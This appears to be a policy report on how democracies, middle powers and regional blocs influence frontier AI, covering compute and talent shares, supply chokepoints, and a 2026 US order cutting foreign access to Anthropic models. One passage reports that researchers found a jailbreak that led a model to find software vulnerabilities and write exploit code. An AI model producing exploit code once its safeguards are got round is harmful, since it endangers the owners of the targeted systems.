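# How democratic states and regional blocs shape the governance of transformative AI

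## What democratic states are trying to govern, and with what means

The governance of transformative AI consists of the laws, public institutions and international agreements governments use to try to steer the most powerful AI systems and the changes they bring. Companies in the United States and China build the most capable systems, but these systems affect the rest of the world too. Most democracies therefore write rules for products made by foreign companies that answer first to another government.

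### Transformative AI and frontier models

*Transformative AI* means AI that changes the economy and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, used the term in 2016 to define the purpose of its AI grants, but found that people kept underestimating how large a change it meant. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser attributed this to loose talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and the industrial revolution changed them more than the Black Death or the two world wars did.

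The definition concerns effects, so a system can meet it without thinking like a person. For that reason, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, preferred "transformative AI" to "artificial general intelligence", but they found the term vague and distinguished three sizes of change. A technology can transform one important domain, as nuclear weapons transformed war. It can spread through the whole economy, as electricity did. Or it can alter the course of civilisation, which in their view only farming and the industrial revolution have done. Changes of all three sizes are practically irreversible. Governments have reason to act even if they don't expect the largest change, because AI that transformed only cyberwarfare would still give the states that control it power over other states.

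How likely any of this is, and how soon it might happen, is still disputed. In 2016 Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, a view Muehlhauser acknowledged was very contentious. Ten years later the Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals, treats it as likely that AI able to automate AI research will exist within a decade. Its tone is clearly more confident, though it refers to a different milestone.

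A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, where "general-purpose" means able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A *frontier developer* is a company or body that trains frontier models. Because the most capable models change from month to month, many lawmakers use a more stable criterion, which is compute, the computing power used in training. California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) counts a model as frontier if its training used more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning.

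A compute threshold is useful in law because a developer can work out before training starts which side of it a model will fall on. But capability doesn't track compute closely enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models his company Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A model can therefore advance the frontier without meeting California's legal definition of a frontier model. The legislators seem to have expected this, because the statute orders a state department to review the definition every year, starting by January 2027.

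### Host states, middle powers and regional blocs

A *host state* is a frontier developer's home country, whose law the developer falls under. Today the host states are the United States and China. Only a host state can regulate the training itself, tax the company, or order it to stop serving customers abroad. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* grants that policy made where companies develop AI has outsized leverage over the whole world, but argues that other countries matter a good deal for how AI affects people's lives.

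France and Canada come closest to being exceptions, since Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) leaves both countries out of the host group because outside estimates put the two companies' models under California's compute threshold. That test looks less reliable after Kaplan's disclosure than it did in the summer. The better reason for leaving them out is that neither company's models are among the most capable. Britain had a stronger candidate in DeepMind, which still works in London but has had an American parent company since Google bought it in 2014.

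A *middle power*, as writers on AI use the term, is a state or bloc that hosts no frontier developer but has weight as a market, supplier, rule-maker or diplomatic actor. Scholars of international relations would find this usage odd, though they have no agreed definition of their own. Patrick (2026), in *The Middle Power Moment*, traces the idea to Giovanni Botero, a sixteenth-century diplomat who meant states strong enough to stand without help from others. Australian and Canadian diplomats revived it after the Second World War to claim a role for their countries in the United Nations. Patrick finds no accepted criteria today and no agreed list of members. According to the Spanish Institute for Strategic Studies (2026), scholars disagree partly over whether the term describes what a state is or what it does. Higgott (2026) thinks the old picture of middle powers as good international citizens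 was always overstated, and Robertson and Carr (2023), in *Is anyone a middle power?*, treat the concept as losing its application to the real world.

Writers on AI mostly avoid this problem by classifying countries by their position in the AI economy. Leicht's *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* includes most advanced economies other than the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues drop the word "advanced" because it would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on model providers in their sample. Chatham House, a London research institute, adds intention to the definition in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), where middle powers are countries that cannot compete with the two leaders but still aim to influence how AI develops. Hardly any of these countries would meet Botero's standard, because they all depend on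 someone else's models.

A definition by position leaves two matters open. One is the form of government: the United Arab Emirates is on Schwab and colleagues' list and is not a democracy. The other is whether countries in the same position want the same things. Elbridge Colby, the US under secretary of defense for policy, argued in July 2026 that middle powers have no coherent basis for alignment, a remark that prompted the German Marshall Fund's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?*

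A *regional bloc* is a group of neighbouring states with common institutions, such as the European Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) or the African Union. The EU and the African Union are both members of the G20. The blocs have very different powers. The EU passes laws that bind companies across all its member states, whereas ASEAN and the African Union work mainly through agreements that each government must carry out at home.

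### Why the United States is a special case

The United States is a democracy like Germany and Japan, but like China it hosts frontier AI developers. American voters, courts and legislatures can set limits on companies whose models people use worldwide, as California has done, while Germans and Kenyans have no vote on those limits.

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its models, less than two weeks after the company announced it was extending the stronger one to institutions in fifteen partner countries. The government later lifted the order. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) took the episode as a reminder that much of the world has frontier AI only as long as the US government allows it.

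Other democracies also disagree with Washington about how free they are to organise without it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) discusses a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters that August, about Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains. The draft said that membership was incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. Its likely target was a new Chinese-led organisation, but the wording is broad enough to cover a group that democracies might form among themselves. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent, so it is weak evidence of policy, though somewhat better evidence of attitude. Patrick describes America's allies as coming to see the United States as "a problem to be managed", though none wants to endanger its protection, which limits how hard they can bargain over AI.

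### Two aims that people often confuse

People who want democracies to do more about AI tend to have two aims and to shift between them. One is to keep democratic government working inside a country, so that voters can still remove their leaders and courts can still stop them. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* describes the fear behind this aim, which is that transformative AI could let a small group gain extreme control over everybody else, in a regime that might survive what usually ends tyrannies, such as revolt or the death of an ageing leader.

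The other aim is for many countries to keep a say in decisions about AI, out of concern that they will be left out. According to Reed, who interviewed him in June 2026, Leicht thinks most countries outside the United States and China will by default bear all of the risk and get almost none of the benefit.

The Astralis Foundation warns of economic and military power that nobody could check, and it expects AI to be safer if a wider range of democratic countries shapes it. These two ideas support each other up to a point, since a country that depends on a foreign supplier for its vital systems will struggle to protect its own institutions. But spreading influence among governments does not by itself make any of them accountable.

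The United Arab Emirates shows that influence over AI can spread to more countries without making governments more accountable. It became the first international partner in Stargate, an American data-centre venture, and Chatham House says it used its capital and energy to win substantial concessions, including access to advanced models. The country now has some weight in AI, but its people still cannot vote out their rulers, who have better tools than before. If an elected government struck a similar bargain in secret and gave the models to its security services, the country would gain influence abroad, but its parliament would lose sight of what the executive was doing at home.

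### The five means of influence

Democracies that host no frontier developer have five main means of influencing those who do.

1. *Law tied to market access*: a state or bloc sets conditions that a developer must meet in order to sell there.
2. *Public testing*: an AI security institute, a public body that tests advanced AI models, finds out what they can do and where their safeguards fail.
3. *Supply-chain leverage*: a state that controls a chokepoint, meaning a step in the supply chain that few firms can perform and others cannot soon replace, bargains with it.
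4. *Joint development*: several states pool money, compute and researchers to build models that they govern together.
5. *Coalitions*: governments agree on common rules or demands and press them as a group.

To use its law in this way, a state needs a market that companies don't want to lose and a regulator able to enforce the conditions. The EU, with its AI Act, is the obvious case, and Brookings accepts that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave. According to Leicht, this influence works, but has limits, because a company compares what it earns in a country with what it costs to operate there, including compliance. If few profitable firms in that country use AI, the company may not offer its full range of products there. He thinks even Europe's influence has recently started to fail.

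Testing depends less on a country's size. Britain set up the first AI safety institute, and other governments copied the model. An institute needs staff good enough to test the strongest systems and access to those systems, whether the developer grants it or a law requires it. It also needs someone with the authority to act on bad results. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacks that authority.

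Very few states hold a chokepoint. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan has TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker. Chatham House would add cheap energy and cool climates, which make Gulf states or Canada attractive places for data centres, and suggests that energy may give middle powers the most leverage. That seems doubtful as long as many countries can supply energy. A government must also control what its company exports, and Washington already has a say over part of this trade because American rules cover some chip-making equipment that foreign firms build with American technology. Still, Winter-Levy and his colleagues find chokepoints valuable in almost every future they consider. Brookings would prefer that nobody use them to apply pressure, because it fears that doing so could lead to confrontation.

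Joint development has the most requirements: capital, electricity, advanced chips, researchers, and an agreement on who is in charge. Ben Harack of the University of Oxford contributed to a proposal for mid-sized economies to attempt it together, so that the United States and China do not alone decide the course of AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead proposes that the United States lead its allies in a shared project, and that states without certified AI regulation be barred from importing advanced chips. Under that plan, an ally would need an American invitation more than money. Funding does not guarantee full independence either. Japan's Noetra, a national effort with 44 investors, plans to train its models on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American jurisdiction.

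Almost any state can join a coalition, but few can lead one. By Patrick's test, members should be relevant to the problem, ready to commit, well resourced, and respected, especially in their own region. Singapore, though small, got American and Chinese researchers to agree on a list of priorities for AI safety research. Binding the host states is much harder than convening their scientists. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) urges Britain to use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but adds that it cannot do so without the United States and China.

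The five means also depend on one another. A law against dangerous capabilities is hard to enforce without testers who can detect them, and testers rely on the developer's goodwill if no law requires it to cooperate. This dependence matters most for countries that have only one of the means. Kenya can write strict duties for model providers, but its market alone gives a frontier developer little reason to comply. Developers would have much more reason to comply if Kenya's neighbours adopted the same rules.

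## Who holds influence over frontier development

The reach of any of the five means depends on what frontier developers need from other countries. Researchers track four indicators that help show this: the computing power in a country, private investment in its AI companies, the notable models its organisations release, and the number of top researchers working there.

### Shares of compute, money, models and talent

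In the table below, the American and Chinese compute shares come from *Geopolitics of AI* by the research group Epoch AI, which used customs and production data to estimate where AI chips have ended up since 2022. The EU's share comes from *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG. The figures on investment and models come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field. The researcher shares come from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, as reported in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

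| | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute, by location | 72% | about 10% | under 5% (EU only) |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 2 |
| Top AI researchers, 2025 | 34.2% | 40.6% | falling |

Estimates of compute agree fairly well on the United States and much less on China. An older count of large chip clusters by Epoch AI put China's share at 15% in May 2025, and MUFG still uses that figure. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own Chinese data as a lower bound because they cover only verified systems. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5% at the end of 2025, but leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that those companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates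 that the chips smuggled through 2025 were equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s, roughly a third of China's compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even the highest of these estimates leaves China far behind the United States.

Stanford HAI cautions that data centre counts ignore size and computing capacity, which makes them misleading. Germany has 529 data centres and Britain 523, both more than China's 449. Germany, Japan and France used to be leaders in high-performance computing, but all three now have marginal shares of large AI clusters.

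Influence over frontier development depends on who owns the compute as well as where it is located. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter. Some of this hardware is or will be in other countries. For example, Google plans to spend $6.4 billion on cloud infrastructure in Germany by 2029. German authorities would have some power over the buildings, but Google would still decide what runs in them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute from larger companies.

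The investment figures are harder to interpret than the compute figures. They show Europe ahead of China, although hardly anyone considers Europe the stronger AI power. This is because Stanford HAI counts private financing rounds but leaves out Chinese government guidance funds, which invested an estimated $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023. The reported 23 to 1 ratio of American to Chinese investment is therefore too high. Still, American private investors put in more in 2025 alone than those funds did in more than two decades.

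Financing rounds also leave out what the largest companies spend on their own data centres. Brookings reports that capital spending by the same five American companies should exceed $700 billion in 2026, much of it for AI. In July the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI computing sites, with up to €10 billion of public money, and it hopes private investors will add €20 billion or more. Little of the American total comes from direct public funding. Stanford HAI calculates that federal AI contracts and grants totalled about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024.

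Model counts depend on a list that Epoch AI curates by hand, and they change as its staff add older releases. Brookings cites a later count from South Korea's science ministry of 59 American, 35 Chinese and eight South Korean models for 2025. Models on the list aren't necessarily frontier models, so South Korea's third place is better evidence that it has an active AI industry than that it hosts frontier development. The models are split even more unevenly between companies and universities than between countries. Of the 95 models in Stanford HAI's count, 87 came from industry and one from academia.

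Talent is the only one of the four measures on which China leads, and its lead is new. In 2022 the American share of top researchers was 46.4% and the Chinese share 27.1%. An earlier series, which sampled authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had 59% at American institutions and 11% at Chinese ones in 2019. Returning researchers account for little of the change. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions and ten in China. The change seems to come from more Chinese researchers never leaving China. The few who return can still matter a lot, since one of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

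The Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers. China has introduced a visa for scientists and generous grants, but has so far had little success in attracting foreigners. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher in China had made the opposite move, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

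Europe has lost ground in elite AI talent, and ETH Zurich and Oxford have dropped out of the top institutions (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). But talent is still the resource middle powers have most of. Stanford HAI's broader count of AI authors and inventors lists 220,520 in the United States, 50,460 in India, 48,520 in Germany and 34,370 in Britain, though it excludes China and so cannot show which country leads. Germany has about 22% as many as the United States, but it drew only 1.4% as much private investment in 2025. On these numbers, Germany lacks capital and compute much more than trained people.

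### Who can stop or change a model at each step

To see who can prevent something, it helps to follow a frontier model from the chips to its users, because national shares don't show this. The table distinguishes the companies involved, the host state, a supplier state (one whose firms make an essential part of the hardware) and a market state (one where the developer wants to sell). A country can be both a supplier state and a market state. *Weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it on suitable hardware.

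| Step | Companies | Host state | Supplier state | Market state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Designers choose what to build and whom to supply | Can license or ban exports | Can hold back manufacturing, machines or memory | Almost no control |
| Data centre | Cloud owners choose the site and which developers get capacity | Controls permits and power at home, and chip exports to sites abroad | Can delay the chips for an expansion | Controls permits and power on its own territory |
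| Training | The developer chooses the data, the methods and when to stop | Can impose duties or order a halt | None once the chips have arrived | Indirect, through conditions on later sale |
| Testing | The developer runs its own tests and decides which outsiders get access | Can require tests or access for its testers | None | Can require tests as a condition of sale |
| Release | The developer chooses the date, the countries and whether to publish the weights | Can block a release or foreign access to it | None | Can keep the model off its own market or set conditions |
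| Use | The developer sets terms and can withdraw a model it hosts | Can order the developer to cut customers off | None | Can restrict uses, impose fines and choose what public bodies buy |

A supplier state has power before a model is trained, and a market state has it mostly afterward. Neither directly controls training, when the developer determines what the model will be able to do. Supplier states affect development slowly, because chips already delivered keep working and refusing to supply more affects only the next generation. A market state can act quickly, but its ban covers only its own territory. People elsewhere can still use the model, including against the country that banned it.

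A state with a large market can gain some influence over training it cannot supervise by setting conditions of sale. If a developer must document its training or run particular tests before it may sell there, it has to start complying long before release. This works only if the developer wants access to the market enough to meet the conditions.

Only the companies and the host state have direct influence at every step. The smuggling figures suggest that the host state's control is incomplete, but its own decisions can matter more than smuggling. In January 2026 the United States began to consider licences, case by case, for exports to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this could permit the sale of up to one million chips, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

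### How the United States and China direct their developers

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes the American approach as a market model led by technology firms and venture capital, on which the government has increasingly imposed security controls. The Chinese approach is state-led and ties AI to surveillance, defence and industrial policy, but selectively allows private innovation. Chinese firms file their algorithms with the authorities, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversees security assessments that the state can audit. The state also invests, and in March 2025 it announced a $138 billion venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies, in addition to the guidance funds.

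The US government had started to build routine oversight of its own. A 2023 executive order directed federal agencies to assess and report on the risks of frontier models. The Trump administration rescinded earlier AI directives in 2025 with an order aimed at American dominance. Since then its interventions have been forceful but irregular. It required a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, later reversed the decision, and then moved to allow sales of the more powerful H200. It also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute about military use of the company's models. The June order on foreign access fits the same pattern.

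When the United States imposes decisions by order and drops them a few weeks later, allied democracies have little to plan around, even if the final outcome is favourable. Under a standing licensing system, however strict, they would at least know what to expect. China's system has more routine procedure, but that does not make the Chinese government's aims any more open to outside scrutiny.

### Whether companies now outweigh states

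Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, argues that the case for middle powers wrongly assumes the state is still the main actor in great-power competition. She is responding to the Canadian prime minister Mark Carney, who told middle powers in January to get "at the table" or end up on the menu. Newman argues that the private sector was already at the table. Her examples include the Starlink satellite network, which provides battlefield intelligence in Ukraine, and AI companies that now do work once reserved for intelligence agencies. Anthropic, for instance, reported that it had disrupted an Iranian plot to use its Claude model to target American warships.

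Newman also compares companies with countries by size, noting that Nvidia's market value is just below Germany's annual GDP and just above Japan's. The comparison is weak because market value is the price investors put on a company's future profits, while GDP is what a country produces in one year. Neither measures the power to give orders, and Nvidia cannot tax anyone or close a border.

The concentration of knowledge is better evidence for her view. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code, and Stanford HAI finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest systems. A legislature that wants to regulate training often has to ask the companies what training now involves. Companies also make most of the decisions in the table because no government has taken them over.

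The dispute between Anthropic and the US government is mixed evidence for Newman's argument. It fits her argument that Anthropic objected to some uses of its product by the US military, which few arms suppliers would dare to do. But the government could retaliate with a designation it had never applied to an American firm, and when it ordered the cut-off in June, Anthropic obeyed. Newman grants that states have not become bystanders. The evidence fits a narrower claim than hers, that companies set the rules by default but a host state can overrule them when it chooses.

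Whom a middle power should bargain with depends partly on who holds influence over frontier development. Its government may find that Google or Anthropic is easier to reach than the White House and offers better terms. But an agreement with a company does not replace one with the company's home government.

### What narrows the gap, and why it gives no say over the next model

Other countries are closer to the frontier in the AI they can use than in the AI they can build. *Open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, trail the best closed models by five to twelve months on benchmarks, according to research Tran cites. In March 2026 the leading American model, from Anthropic, was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, by the measure Stanford HAI (2026) uses. Brookings notes that near-frontier Chinese open-weight models are available at very low marginal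 cost, and sees this as a reason for middle powers not to spend heavily on duplicating them.

Reaching a given level of capability also takes fewer resources than it used to, partly because training methods have improved. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, but Stanford HAI reports comparable results on several benchmarks, including a mathematics contest for school students. The two models may still differ on other tasks. Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's training runs suggests that efficiency also matters for the most advanced models. Running models requires less hardware too. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

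All this gives a country a fallback. It can run a downloaded model on its own servers and adapt it to its own language, and no foreign government can switch the model off. The fallback's value depends on the *frontier premium*, the gap in usefulness between the best models and cheap or open alternatives. A country that turns down bad terms for the best model loses little if the premium is small, but it loses much more if the premium is large, for example because only the newest models can find certain flaws in software.

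But falling back on open models gives a country no say over how future models are developed, mainly because of timing. By the time a country can download a model, its developer has already decided which abilities to train, which safeguards to add and whether any test result was bad enough to stop. The developer is also already training a successor. If that successor is dangerous, others may face the danger months before they have a comparable model for defense. The supply of open models isn't guaranteed either. A developer cannot take back weights it has published, but it can decide not to publish the next set, and its host state could tell it not to.

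Falling costs don't necessarily help the followers catch up, because the leaders benefit from them too. A developer with far more compute than its rivals can use a cheaper training method to build a stronger model instead of saving the money. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a country has to build quickly just to keep its share. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have 21 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2031. That is about 70% of what the world had at the end of 2025, but the forecast puts Europe's share of global compute at only around 5%.

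## What happens when a host state cuts off access

Most countries get frontier AI as a service from a company abroad, which runs the model on its own servers and can switch it off. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of its two newest models. The restrictions lasted only 18 days, but they remain the best evidence of how reliable an ally's access is when the host state changes its policy.

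### The order and its withdrawal

Until then Anthropic had been widening access. In April it gave about 50 organisations a preview of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, to search their own software. On 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* announced that about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, would join the programme. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* listed fourteen of the countries, including Germany, France, India, Japan and South Korea. Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) reported that the new members included communications operators.

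On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners, while Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, went on sale to the public. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, the company received a US government directive to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the shutdown that day. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, by several accounts, this was the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

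The government cited national security but gave Anthropic no details in the letter, so most of the public account of its reasons comes from the company. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a *jailbreak*, a way round the model's safeguards. The researchers used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is right, the order denied allies a capability they could already get from a Chinese company that American licensing does not control.

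The government also put pressure on OpenAI, though less formally. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Winter-Levy and his co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment go further, writing that the government barred a public release. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the government's reviews unsustainable. Such a request may be harder to contest than an order because it leaves less for a court to examine.

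Access came back in stages. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees. Anthropic then reconnected organisations it describes as American, so a German engineer at one of them could use the model again while a company in Germany could not. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about expanding Mythos 5 access to its international partners.

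In return, Anthropic promised US agencies early access to major new models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. The department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). The terms will affect when and how future models reach allied countries, but the parties to them are Anthropic, an American company, and the US government.

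### The legal basis

Lutnick used the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies his letter as an "is informed" notice, which the government uses to tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Formally, the government imposed a licence requirement, not a ban, but it took effect at once and Anthropic had no licence. The requirement applied to exports "to any destination worldwide", in the wording that News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprinted from Bloomberg.

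The letter's legal basis looks weak. The regulation it cited concerns military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners from every country. It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. Under the regulations, a company that "releases" technology to a foreigner in the United States has in effect exported it to that person's home country. But Fable 5 users receive answers without seeing the model's weights or code, and the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

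The government's best reply is that access could leak the technology through *distillation*, or training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. A foreign laboratory that asks enough questions can copy some of the model's abilities this way. According to the Harvard Law Review, this argument is probably not enough, because US rules on releases to foreigners exempt compiled programs, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from them.

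Americans could challenge the order in court and through Congress, but members of the Bundestag or the Japanese Diet cannot summon the US officials involved. A firm called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, had already asked Lutnick for his evidence and legal authority, and whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute describes (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026).

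A court ruling against the order would not protect other countries from future cutoffs, since Congress could pass a law that authorizes them more clearly. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent statutory process. Such a law would probably give foreign customers more warning, but the US government would still make the decision.

### Why allies got no exemption

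The order divided people by nationality and did not distinguish between friendly and hostile countries. This is partly because a user in Canada can get round a safeguard as easily as a user anywhere else, so an alliance between governments offers little reassurance about individual customers. Haste may also have contributed. An interagency review would normally let the State Department raise allies' interests, but Kessler confirmed that no review took place.

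Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, alongside US agencies and private groups, but British users still lost access to the model along with everyone else. The department later granted exemptions to organisations, not countries, so an allied government could not claim one on the strength of its alliance. Chatham House lists this sort of exposure among the drawbacks of aligning with an AI superpower, because the junior partner has little room for manoeuvre if the senior partner's priorities shift.

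Allied governments have not settled on a common response. Winter-Levy et al. found that some were backing national models and others were looking for a chokepoint or betting on faster adoption, while many had yet to make a serious move.

### What users lost, and how fast they could switch

Most users lost little in June, mainly because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and few hospitals, ministries or banks could have built a service around it. Anthropic's other models kept working, and a firm that had moved its programmers to Fable 5 could probably move them back the same evening.

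An organisation that has built a product or public service on a model needs longer. Its staff must test a replacement on their own cases and rewrite instructions tuned to the old model, and they may need approval to send data to a new supplier. A town council might replace the assistant on its website in days, but replacing a system that helps assess benefit claims or medical scans would probably take weeks or months. Organisations like these would have suffered if the order had covered all of Anthropic's models, or every American developer's.

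Even in June, security teams had no equal substitute for Mythos 5. Anthropic describes it as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so a telephone company that fell back on a weaker model would probably miss flaws that Mythos 5 could find. Foreign partners may have kept the older Mythos preview, since Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. But a handful of American firms had a two-month head start with the preview, according to Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, which predicts similar delays with future models. It also says that a recent executive order gives the US government exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days before their public release.

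The restored model was also slightly less useful for ordinary work. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during routine coding. Foreign customers had to accept that trade-off without taking part in the negotiation.

### Four scenarios for the value of access

The losses would have been much greater if the order had come when every rival model was far behind, or if it had lasted two years. Winter-Levy and his colleagues build their four scenarios from two similar variables, the speed of frontier progress and the size of the frontier premium. The costs in the table's last column are inferences from those variables, not their estimates.

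| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Cost of losing access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Low, because a cheaper model does nearly the same work |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Low at first; the greater danger is failing to adapt in time |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | A lasting handicap, but with time to negotiate |
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | High, and growing for as long as the cut-off lasts |

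In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy. More compute brings dramatic gains, developers learn to prevent distillation, and American export controls help preserve a lead in chips. The gap between American and Chinese models widens. As models gain stronger military and hacking abilities, national security agencies push to restrict them, and allies lobby for their own tier of access, particularly for government agencies. The authors think the best option for some middle powers in this world is a position in the supply chain, or some other form of interdependence, that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off.

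When the premium is small, a country has much less reason to pay for guaranteed access. It gains more from using available models, as the name Adopt for Advantage suggests. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* similarly argues that middle powers could not have won the race and do not need to, and that they have working economies and bureaucracies to transform. That advice suits both small-premium worlds, but in Chokepoint World it could leave a country badly exposed to a cut-off, since the country would rely heavily on foreign models without having any leverage.

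Because nobody knows which scenario will occur, the paper advises governments to keep their options open, gather information and hedge against the most dangerous ones. It also warns against waiting for certainty, arguing that Taiwan would be worse off today if it had not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, long before the benefits were clear.

The paper acknowledges that its two variables are not fully independent. One reason is that the same delay matters far more when progress is fast. If the alternatives trail the best model by six months and the relevant abilities double every year, the best model is about 1.4 times as capable. If those abilities double every three months, it is four times as capable. The premium can therefore stay small when progress is fast only if the alternatives stay within weeks of the best model.

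The premium also varies by task, which a four-box chart doesn't show. Anthropic's tests suggest it was close to zero for the flaws in the Amazon report. The company's own description of Mythos 5 implies it was large for the hardest work on software vulnerabilities. In the same year, a country could be in Adopt for Advantage for office work and in Chokepoint World for cyber defence.

### Britain in two of the scenarios

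The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* treats model access as one of the critical uncertainties from which it builds five possible futures. British users affected by a cutoff could include a hospital that uses an American frontier model to summarise patient records and an electricity network operator that uses one to search its control software for flaws.

In Adopt for Advantage, a cut-off is an expensive nuisance. The hospital moves to an open-weight model on British servers, and its doctors spend some weeks checking the summaries. The network operator also loses little by switching, because the best model finds only slightly more flaws than the replacement. The government would benefit from writing contracts that let public bodies change suppliers and from paying for trials of a fallback in advance, but a large payment for guaranteed frontier access would be mostly wasted.

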